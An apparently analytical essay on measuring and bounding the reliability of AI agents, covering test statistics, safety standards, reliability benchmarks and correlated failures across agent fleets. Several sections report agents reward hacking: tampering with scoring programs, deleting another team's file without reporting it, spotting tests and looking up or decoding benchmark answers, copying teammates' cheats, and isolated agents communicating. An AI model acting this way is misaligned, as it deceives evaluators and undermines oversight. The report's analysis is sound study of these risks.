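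Shi and colleagues apply the ratio to a real incident. In December 2025, users of a Chinese phone with a built-in AI agent, the Doubao AI Phone, reportedly found their WeChat and Alipay accounts frozen. They had asked the agent to grab tickets or flash-sale goods, and it tapped the screen so fast that the apps' defences took it for a malicious bot. Shi and colleagues give full marks to the user's instruction, 0.9 to the intent and 0.2 to the plan, because nobody taps every 50 milliseconds. They rate the risk at 0.9. The ratio is

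(1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2) ÷ 0.9 = 0.2

which is far below their threshold of 1.2, so the system would have blocked the taps.

Blocking them was the right decision, but the numbers do little to support it. Shi and colleagues assigned the scores by hand. With a risk of 0.9, even perfect trust would give a ratio of only 1.11, so the agent could not have bought a ticket unprompted at any speed, and the tapping did not affect whether it passed the threshold. If someone else had rated the risk at 0.15, the same plan would have reached a ratio of 1.2 and gone ahead.

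The inputs have no agreed unit. Shi and colleagues suggest measuring confidentiality in bits of leaked information and reversibility by the cost of restoring the system. Taking the higher of the two requires a rule for converting bits to dollars, which they don't provide. *Recursive Governance* (2026) has a similar problem. It rates an agent's impact from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5, but an impact of 10, such as direct access to a trading system, could easily be a thousand times worse than a 5. Scores like these can help a company decide which agents to review first, but they can't establish whether the company would survive an error.

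### Finding the moments when a mistake matters most

Another approach is to find the few decisions in a long run where a mistake would do serious damage. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) studied agents that had learned to play video games by trial and error. They define a decision's safety margin as the number of random actions the agent could take from that point before its expected score falls by more than a chosen amount. In the tennis game Pong, the margin is large while the ball is far away and shrinks to zero as the ball reaches the paddle.

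To measure how much a mistake lowers the score, the researchers save the game, replay it many times with random moves inserted, and compare the scores. This is too slow to do during play, so they use a quick substitute, how strongly the agent prefers its best available move to its worst. From 1,000 sampled moments, they work out how this preference relates to the measured loss and set margins that should hold 95% of the time. They checked the underlying loss estimates against moments they had set aside, and the estimates held about as often as intended.

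The best-known result comes from the shooting game Beamrider, where 47% of one type of agent's deaths came at moments in the lowest 5% of safety margins. If the margins were unrelated to deaths, the figure would be about 5%. Grushin and colleagues suggest that a person who supervised only that 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the deaths.

This is encouraging but far from a working alarm. For the other type of agent they tested, the figure was 22%. They took the reading one step before each death, which may be too late for a person to help, and nobody intervened in the tests. The method also depends on replaying the same moment many times, which is easy in a game but usually impossible with a live payment system. An agent that runs on a language model also rarely acts at random. Its typical mistake is a plausible action, like deleting a volume that seems to belong to staging, and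 this could do much more or much less damage than a random action.

Later researchers have applied similar measures to language models. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. At 294 points in 70 tasks, they had the model choose its next action again several times and recorded how much the final score varied. Over half of the choices made almost no difference, while about 10% mattered a great deal. The critical choices tended to be those where the model was least certain, and estimating this uncertainty takes fairly little compute. They used this finding to make training more efficient, but did not test whether it could guide supervision.

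Other work looks for critical steps after a run has ended. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) has a model search a failed run for the one error whose correction would have led to success. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) ranks the transitions between types of step by how common they are and how much they differ between successful and failed runs. Both could help engineers find a recurring fault, but neither would provide a warning before the damage occurs.

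All of these measures also define a loss as a lower score or a failed task, which is a serious gap for agents with broad authority. An agent could complete its task perfectly and delete a customer's database along the way. The deletion would not count as a critical step unless the score covered the database.

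## Showing that errors are rare enough

A firm that knows what error rate it can tolerate, such as the refund agent's one in a million, still needs evidence that its agent meets that limit. The most obvious evidence is a long series of error-free tests, and a short calculation gives the number of tests needed.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes a harmful error with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is large, a long clean run would be surprising. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

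(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without an error put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 0.3%, so an agent that issues 1,000 refunds a day could still get three wrong every day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without an error. The crew of the carrier *Enterprise* set its arresting gear about a million times without losing an aircraft to a wrong setting, and even that record only bounds the loss rate at about three in a million.

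A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and a second raises it to 6.3/*n*. A firm that saw one error in three million trials would need another 1.7 million error-free ones to support the same limit.

Good agents will often fail this test. An agent whose true error rate is exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without an error. It would need a true error rate of about one in 58 million to have a 95% chance.

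Software agents can be tested quickly. If a test refund takes 30 seconds, 1,000 copies of the agent can complete three million in 25 hours. Checking the results is harder. If a checking program overlooks one error in five, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. If the program also raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 trials, somebody has to investigate about 3,000 false alarms.

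### Where testing runs out

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing could not establish the reliability that engineers wanted for the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems that may fail at most about once in ten million to a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take 342 years.

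Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how quickly testers stop finding bugs, but this still required far too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. However, experiments had found that separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, and proving that such joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as before.

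Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* frames the argument in terms of how confident an observer should be. An observer who starts with no useful information and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To justify 99% confidence, the system would need to have run for about 99,000 hours without failure. A careful development process, a simple design or a mathematical proof can justify more confidence, but in their view not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They favoured designs that depend less on the software.

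The refund firm could follow this advice by testing its agent and a separate payment limit individually. Suppose the agent attempts a ruinous refund at most one time in 10,000, and the limit fails to block at most one in 100 of those attempts. Together they let through a ruinous refund at most one time in a million. To show this, the firm would need 30,000 trials of the agent and 300 of the limit, all without a failure, instead of three million of the agent alone. These smaller tests are enough only if the two fail independently, which is plausible because the limit only compares two numbers.

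### Targets in aviation and industry

Airliner designers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. According to European guidance on aircraft systems, there had historically been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one such accident per ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an airliner had about 100 potentially catastrophic kinds of failure and divided the limit equally among them to get one per billion hours for each.

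Regulators do not ask manufacturers to demonstrate this rate by testing software. The main standard for flight software, DO-178C, instead requires more thorough planning, review and testing for software whose failure would have worse consequences. It does not assign a failure rate to a program.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets numerical bands called safety integrity levels. They apply to a protective function, such as closing a valve when pressure gets too high, and cover only dangerous failures. The standard has one set of bands for functions needed no more than once a year and another for functions needed more often or continuously.

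| Level | Chance of failure when needed (rarely used functions) | Clean trials to reach the band | Failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Clean hours to reach the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | 30 million (3,400 years) |
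| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> | 300 million (34,000 years) |

The trials and hours come from the rule of three, not from the standard. They show why a rarely used protective function is much easier to justify than a controller that must never fail. If a process exceeds its limit once a year and a level 2 function misses at most one excess in 100, accidents should happen at most once a century, and 300 trials without a miss could support that claim. As with aircraft, the standard also prescribes software development methods instead of relying on tests alone.

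### How reliable agents have become

These standards assume a precise definition of failure and a known set of operating conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that agents have neither yet, since an agent may meet web pages, tools and requests that nobody listed in advance. They therefore measure twelve aspects of an agent's behaviour, grouped into four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results for 15 models.

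| Dimension | What the researchers measure | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | 0.69 and 0.84 |
| Robustness | Whether success survives faulty tools, new data formats and reworded requests | 0.84 and 0.99 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | 0.43 and 0.84 |
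| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how seriously | 0.77 and 1.00 |

The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks, and ran every task five times with each model. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve the web and files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. They also reworded the requests, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

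Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, improved only slightly. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability still lags, but by less, when both are measured by their distance from a perfect score. Between the worst and best agents, the share of failed tasks falls by about three-quarters, from 83% to 20%, and the shortfall in reliability falls by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13.

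The score also has to be read with care, because it is not the chance that an agent works properly. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *s* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is

(2*s* − 1)²

This gives 1 for five successes in five runs, 0.36 for four, and 1 again for none. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 because it fails so regularly, better than several agents that are right far more often. (The first version of the formula gave zero to every mixed result, which exaggerated the problem until readers found the mistake.)

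The predictability results matter most to a firm that plans to have a person review only doubtful actions. Newer models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but many still cannot predict which tasks they will fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the most accurate agent scores only 0.54 at separating its successes from its failures, and the best score by any agent is 0.75. A person who reviewed only low-confidence actions would therefore miss many errors.

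Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average because averages hide rare disasters. Their safety score is

1 − (chance of breaking a rule × average severity when it happens)

An agent that behaves well in 99% of tasks and does the worst possible damage in the other 1% would score 0.99. The agent would look excellent when that score was averaged with its scores on the other dimensions.

Reporting safety separately avoids that problem but does not measure tail loss. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1, so deleting a company's only database can count at most four times as much as a small mistake. The scores also depend on a language model's judgement. The results are still a useful warning, especially for the refund firm, because incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench.

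The experiment was far too small to establish a rate like one in a million, and the researchers did not try to. It ran 26 tasks five times each, for 130 trials. Even if no trial had contained a violation, the rule of three would only have put the violation rate below 2.3%. Repeating the same 26 tasks also provides less evidence about new tasks than running 130 different ones would.

*New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study with 14 models, described the findings as tentative. The final version added models such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The new models were much more accurate, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models that the study does not cover.

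### Cheating is a different kind of failure

Some of those newer models appear in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests covers reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on its work without properly doing the work, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals in New*, reports scores from 0.8% to 62.8%.

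| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The exact ranking is uncertain. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model may or may not cheat more than its closest rivals. But uncertainty of that size cannot explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

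An accidental error, like two swapped digits, happens more or less at random, so more trials give a better estimate of how often it occurs. Cheating depends much more on opportunity. An agent may cheat almost every time it finds a shortcut but never otherwise, so three million trials without a shortcut would not reveal that it cheats. Cheating can also corrupt the count, because if an agent makes a failed task look successful, the tester records a clean trial.

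Cheating is hard to separate from error in practice. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, according to Faisal, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. This counts as cheating because the agent crossed a boundary to reach its goal, but it closely resembles the wrong guess at PocketOS, and the other team loses its file whether the agent cheated or guessed wrong.

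Counts of cheating are probably too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search test records for prohibited actions, and treats the results as lower bounds because the model misses some cases. People confirmed every case of cheating that NIST reports from its search of old test records, but NIST warns that the search may have missed others.

Cheating is also only part of what goes wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. A language model labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 17.2% as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints, but they suggest that a low cheating score does not guarantee a low rate of harmful errors.

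### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The rule of three treats all clean trials alike, although some may have come much closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic.

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so every request has some probability of producing a particular harmful answer. For most requests this probability is negligible, but the more requests a model handles, the more likely it is to receive one with a much higher probability. To estimate this risk, researchers measure the probabilities for a small sample of requests, fit a line to the highest probabilities after a logarithmic transformation, and extend the line to the number of requests expected in real use. Engineers use similar statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century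 from a few decades of records.

In the simplest version of the pattern, the worst probability is 10<sup>−*k*</sup>, and *k* shrinks by a constant proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose *k* is 8 for the worst of 100 requests and shrinks by a quarter each time:

| Number of requests | *k* | Chance that the worst request produces the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
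| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

A firm that tried each of 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But by measuring how likely each request is to produce one, it could still forecast serious trouble at a million requests. A developer can calculate the tiny probability of an exact phrase from the model's probabilities for each word, without waiting for the phrase to appear.

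Jones and colleagues tested forecasts that covered up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had measured. For dangerous information, such as instructions for making harmful chemicals, 86% of their forecasts of the worst risk were within a factor of ten of the measured value. For undesirable choices such as seeking power, their average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method.

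These results are good for such a long extrapolation, but being off by a factor of ten matters when the limit is strict. A forecast of one error in three million could correspond to a true rate of one in 300,000, more than three times what the refund firm can tolerate. The method also requires testers to define the harmful behaviour in advance and to sample requests like those the model will receive in use. Outside companies may find it hard to apply because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, developers of leading models generally do not give customers the internal probabilities it requires.

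Extrapolating from a sample cannot predict errors whose cause is missing from that sample. Until Knight Capital reused the old flag in 2012, no normal order could have activated Power Peg, so even a perfect record of past orders would not have revealed that risk.

### What weakens an estimate

AI systems change often, and Pan and colleagues argue that measured results support a claim only about the exact configuration tested. When a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, they recommend retesting whatever the change affects.

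This makes it hard to gather enough evidence from experience. At 1,000 refunds a day, the refund firm would need more than eight years to observe three million. If it replaced the model every three months, each version would handle about 90,000 refunds, and even a perfect record would show only that the error rate was below one in 30,000. The firm could carry some evidence over from one version to the next only if it had good reason to believe that the new version makes similar errors.

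Changes to tools can matter even when the model stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues renamed or rearranged data and found that agents coped well, but they caution that they tried only some of the changes agents meet in practice and left out database migrations and new API versions.

Test tasks may also differ from real ones. Suppose 1% of refunds are in a foreign currency, where the agent errs once in 1,000 times, and it never errs on the rest. Its true error rate is one in 100,000, ten times the one-in-a-million limit. If the test includes only refunds in the domestic currency, the agent will complete three million trials without an error and seem to meet the limit. Running 100 test cases 30,000 times each has the same weakness, because it covers only 100 situations.

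How often an agent cheats can also depend on its teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents worked on problems with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% did if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. A rate measured on single agents could therefore be much too low for a team.

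Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of its test cases and makes no errors on those, but errs on one in 100,000 of the others. Its measured error rate would be one in a million, but if it never mistakes real work for a test, its error rate in deployment would be ten times higher.

Models do find such clues. While auditing their experiment, Rabanser's team found that agents could read the answers to some GAIA tasks in an input file, see the benchmark's name in other files' paths, and look up answers on websites that had copied them. The team blocked all three before producing the final results. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them.

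A firm can reduce this problem, and make the tasks more representative, by testing on copies of real cases and recording the agent's actions without carrying them out. But the copies have to respond realistically to whatever the agent does, which is much easier to achieve for a refund than for a week of work on a live computer system.

### Whether better models will be enough

Optimists think agents will soon make so few errors that these difficulties stop mattering, and there is some evidence for this. In the Princeton study, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5.

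Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. 4o4-ai's *New paper towards a science of AI agent reliability* reports that a straight line through the scores would reach 100% in about three years, but that Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. If an agent errs once in 100 tasks and each tenfold improvement takes two years, it would need eight years to reach one error in a million. A straight line is therefore a poor way to predict when the last few errors will disappear, though progress could well be faster than in this example, especially if developers start training agents for reliability as well as accuracy.

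A second objection is that people give better agents more to do. Suppose a new model errs a tenth as often, so its owner gives it five times as many tasks and access to four times as much money. The expected loss doubles, because 0.1 × 5 × 4 = 2, and the largest possible loss quadruples. The owner may also stop reviewing the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent with a 90% success rate can be a useful assistant when a person checks its output but unacceptable on its own.

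According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if it happens no more often, because stronger models could find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect.

There is less evidence that agents' authority grows as fast as their reliability. Nobody seems to have tracked over several years how much money or how many systems agents can reach, and only about 2% of the firms that answered the Bank of England's survey had agents with broad autonomy. Firms also choose how much authority to give an agent, unlike the error rate of a model they buy from someone else. A firm could reduce its expected loss by installing a better model and leaving its permissions unchanged.

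Better models are therefore the most convincing solution when the firm can already survive the worst error, because it can then monitor the error rate in use and make changes if the rate is too high. A firm with a thin margin cannot do this, since the first error it observes may ruin it. If it relies on the model alone, it has to know before deployment that the error rate is low enough. For a limit like one in a million, it may not be able to find out before the next model arrives.

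## When many agents fail together

Even if thorough testing shows that a company would survive an agent's worst mistake, running a hundred copies could still ruin the company. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake that costs $1,000, and the company can absorb a loss of $10,000, so the margin of safety for one agent is 10. If the copies err independently, the company loses $1,000 on an average day, and the chance that more than ten copies err on the same day is less than one in 100 million. Now suppose a shared fault makes all hundred err together on one day in a hundred. The average loss is still $1,000 a day, but the company loses $100,000 on the day they err, so the margin is 0.1.

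A common-mode failure, as engineers call it, happens when many systems fail together because something they share goes wrong, such as a model, a supplier, an update or a price feed. AI agents often share a model because few companies train their own. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that relying heavily on a few outside providers increases operational risk for firms and public authorities.

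### Why adding agents does not remove the shared part

Nagaraj and Lee illustrate the problem with a simulated fleet of customer-service agents. They calculate how much money the owner needs to hold for each agent to cover its recoverable losses 99% of the time.

| Fleet | Buffer per agent | Buffer for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | $2,245 | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 | About $39,000 |
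| 256 agents on one model | $782 | About $200,000 |

The expected loss is only $59 per agent, so nearly all of the single agent's $2,245 buffer covers larger-than-expected losses. Independent agents rarely have such losses at the same time, so they need a much smaller buffer per agent. For the same reason, an insurer with 256 houses in different towns can predict its fire claims quite well. If all 256 houses are on one flood plain, insuring more houses there doesn't make its flood claims more predictable.

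The same point in symbols: let *σ*² be the variance of one agent's loss (a measure of how widely it swings), and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two agents' losses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in step. The variance of the average loss across *K* agents is

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*K*)

The second term shrinks as the fleet grows, but the first does not depend on *K*. By this measure, *K* agents spread risk only as well as *K* ÷ (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.25, a fleet of 256 and a fleet of a million each spread risk about as well as four independent agents.

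As in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of a single agent, the dollar figures are illustrative and the shared factor is an attack, though they argue that a bad update has the same effect if it hits the whole fleet at once. They overstate their result when they write that such a fleet earns "zero diversification credit", because pooling the agents still cut the buffer by about two-thirds, from $2,245 to $782.

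Another of their results is more useful to someone who tests agents. When they raised the strength of the shared factor from 0.55 to 0.80, a single session still stayed within every loss limit they had set. A company that examines its agents one at a time would therefore see nothing wrong, however closely the agents' failures were linked.

### CrowdStrike's faulty file

The clearest recent example, which did not involve AI, came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a new file of detection settings to Falcon, its program for spotting attacks on Windows computers. The file required 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's automatic check had approved the file because the check was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs.

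CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of Windows computers. But many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Withdrawing the file did not help machines that could no longer start, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

Many customers had stayed on an older version of Falcon so that others would find the bugs first. This was a reasonable precaution, but it failed for all of them together because CrowdStrike sent the same settings files to every version at once.

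A company that rents its AI model from a vendor is in a similar position. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this advisory group said that firms may have little control over vendors' changes, which often come at short notice, and that this could be a source of correlated risk. A bad model update could also be harder to notice than CrowdStrike's file, because an agent that starts refunding the wrong customers slightly more often keeps working, whereas a crashed computer is obvious within seconds.

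### Different models, similar mistakes

Companies often have one agent check another, but the check is less useful the more often both fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents in which the first handed its work to the second. Across 18,000 missions, two agents running on the same small Mistral model both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one failed.

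If each agent fails in 1% of missions, two independent agents would both fail in 0.01%. With a 90% overlap, both would fail in about 0.95%, so the second agent would succeed in only about one in twenty of the missions where the first fails. Some of the overlap could come from the handoff, because a bad result from the first agent can spoil the second agent's work. But the overlap shrank significantly when Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced one agent's model with a different one, so the shared model accounts for part of it. Using a different model from another vendor did not shrink the overlap any further.

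*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two good models that both give the right answer would then both be marked wrong.

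Models' errors match even more closely in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, while human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people are worth about two. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from earlier research on other questions. Newer models have since replaced these three, but Kim's finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect the newer models' errors to be less correlated.

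Shared errors can also harm people outside the firms that use the models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Part of this gap is legitimate, because any competent recruiter would reject applicants who suit the job badly. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has nowhere else to apply, even though each firm only turned down one candidate who looked unsuitable.

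Combining models helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which mixing models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if the models failed independently.

A vote can also do worse than its best member. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times each. The weakest model failed in 30 of its 90 runs, the best in none, and the majority vote in one. The sample is too small to rank the vote against the best model, but the vote clearly protected against the weakest model's errors. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that the software counting the votes can also fail, and adding agents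 cannot make the system more reliable than that software. If it failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

All this makes the correlation between agents hard to estimate from a few tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against fitting the standard credit-risk model, in which one hidden factor drives every failure. If real failures follow another pattern, collecting more data only narrows the estimate around the wrong number. Nagaraj and Lee's simulation uses a model of this kind, which is fine for an illustration but would be risky for setting a real buffer. Without measurements, the only safe assumption about two agents checking each other is that whenever the better one fails, the other fails too.

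### Trading agents that react alike

Agents can also cause harm together when none of them makes a mistake. Suppose 50 firms each have an agent that sells a share if its price falls 3% in a day, and each firm's sale lowers the price by another 0.1%. One sale hardly matters, but if all 50 agents sell, the price drops a further 5%, which may trigger other agents set to sell only after a larger fall. Each firm could have tested its agent on years of past prices without discovering this, because its test would include only its own sale.

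*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, examined how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. In April 2025 the committee wrote in the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, amplifying shocks. That October, Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets yet, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By June 2026 deputy governor Sarah Breeden was warning that agents could amplify volatility if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

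The warnings became more specific in November 2026, with Jakubowski reporting Hall's view that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity. That supply comes from firms ready to buy when others want to sell. If their agents all withdraw at once, sellers may find no buyers at any reasonable price.

Two weeks later, the committee wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". It added that advances in AI were deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. Business Quarter reports that the committee also considered payments and savings. Agents could move deposits faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner intended.

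None of this is evidence that agents have already amplified a crash, and their use in the most important parts of finance is still limited. But the mechanism does not depend on AI being unreliable, so better models would not necessarily remove it. They could even make it worse if they converge on the same best response to a piece of news.

### What lowers the shared risk

Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. This works best against a vendor's failure. If a company spreads 256 agents evenly over four vendors, a bad update from one reaches only 64 agents. It works less well against ordinary mistakes, because different models often make the same ones.

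Diversity also raises the average error rate if the alternatives are worse. Suppose the best model makes one error in 1,000 tasks and the next best makes one in 100. Moving half the work to the second model raises the average number of errors per 1,000 tasks from 1 to 5.5. A company that could easily survive its worst case should probably stay with the best model, while one with a thin margin may be right to accept more small errors to make its worst case smaller.

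A company that mixes models should choose them by testing whether their errors differ, not by vendor. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from another model family did not share fewer errors with the original judge. Accuracy depended more on how differently the two stages erred. Replacing the judge's verdict with a second stage's verdict added 10 points where their errors were least alike and 3 points where they were most alike, though this comes from only six arrangements. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that retraining the same AI judge from a different random start adds little variety. It also showed that a few similar judges can swing a vote, since removing one group with similar errors corrected 150 of 319 wrong majority verdicts. But the researchers already knew which verdicts were wrong, and a company would not know which group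 to remove.

Segmentation limits errors that spread from agent to agent by dividing a fleet into groups that have separate credentials and data and cannot affect each other. Rabanser and colleagues describe how something one agent makes up can become an accepted premise for every agent that reads its output. Suppose each agent sends its results to ten others, and each recipient has a 9% chance of repeating an error it receives. One error leads to 0.9 more on average, those lead to 0.81, and so on, for a total of ten including the first. If each agent sends its results to only five others, the total falls below two. If each error leads to more than one new error on average, a mistake could spread through the whole fleet.

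Segmentation would not have stopped CrowdStrike's file from crashing machines, because each machine received the file from the same source rather than from another machine. Segmentation also requires that agents actually be isolated. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, which undermines any estimate that treats such agents as independent. Even a legitimate shared channel can spread failures. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a cheat from their teammates' submissions.

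A staggered update goes to a small group first and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. It adopted staggered releases for these files afterwards. Staggering works very well for faults that appear immediately but much less well for rare ones. If a new model version makes a harmful error once in 10,000 tasks and the first group completes 1,000 tasks, there is a 90% chance that no error appears before the update goes to everyone. The first group would have to complete about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

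Waiting is also risky when the update is a repair, because the rest of the fleet keeps the old fault until it is updated. The company that runs the agents may not control the timing, either. If a vendor replaces a model for all its customers overnight, a customer can stagger the change only if the vendor keeps the old version available.

### A cap on the whole fleet

Diversity, segmentation and staggering are all meant to make failures coincide less often. A cap on the fleet's total exposure limits the loss even if every agent fails at once. The company with a hundred agents could cap their combined payments at $5,000 a day. Since it can absorb $10,000, its margin would be 2, and it would not need to estimate how correlated the agents' failures are. Separate caps for each agent would have to be very small to do this, because a hundred limits of $1,000 add up to $100,000.

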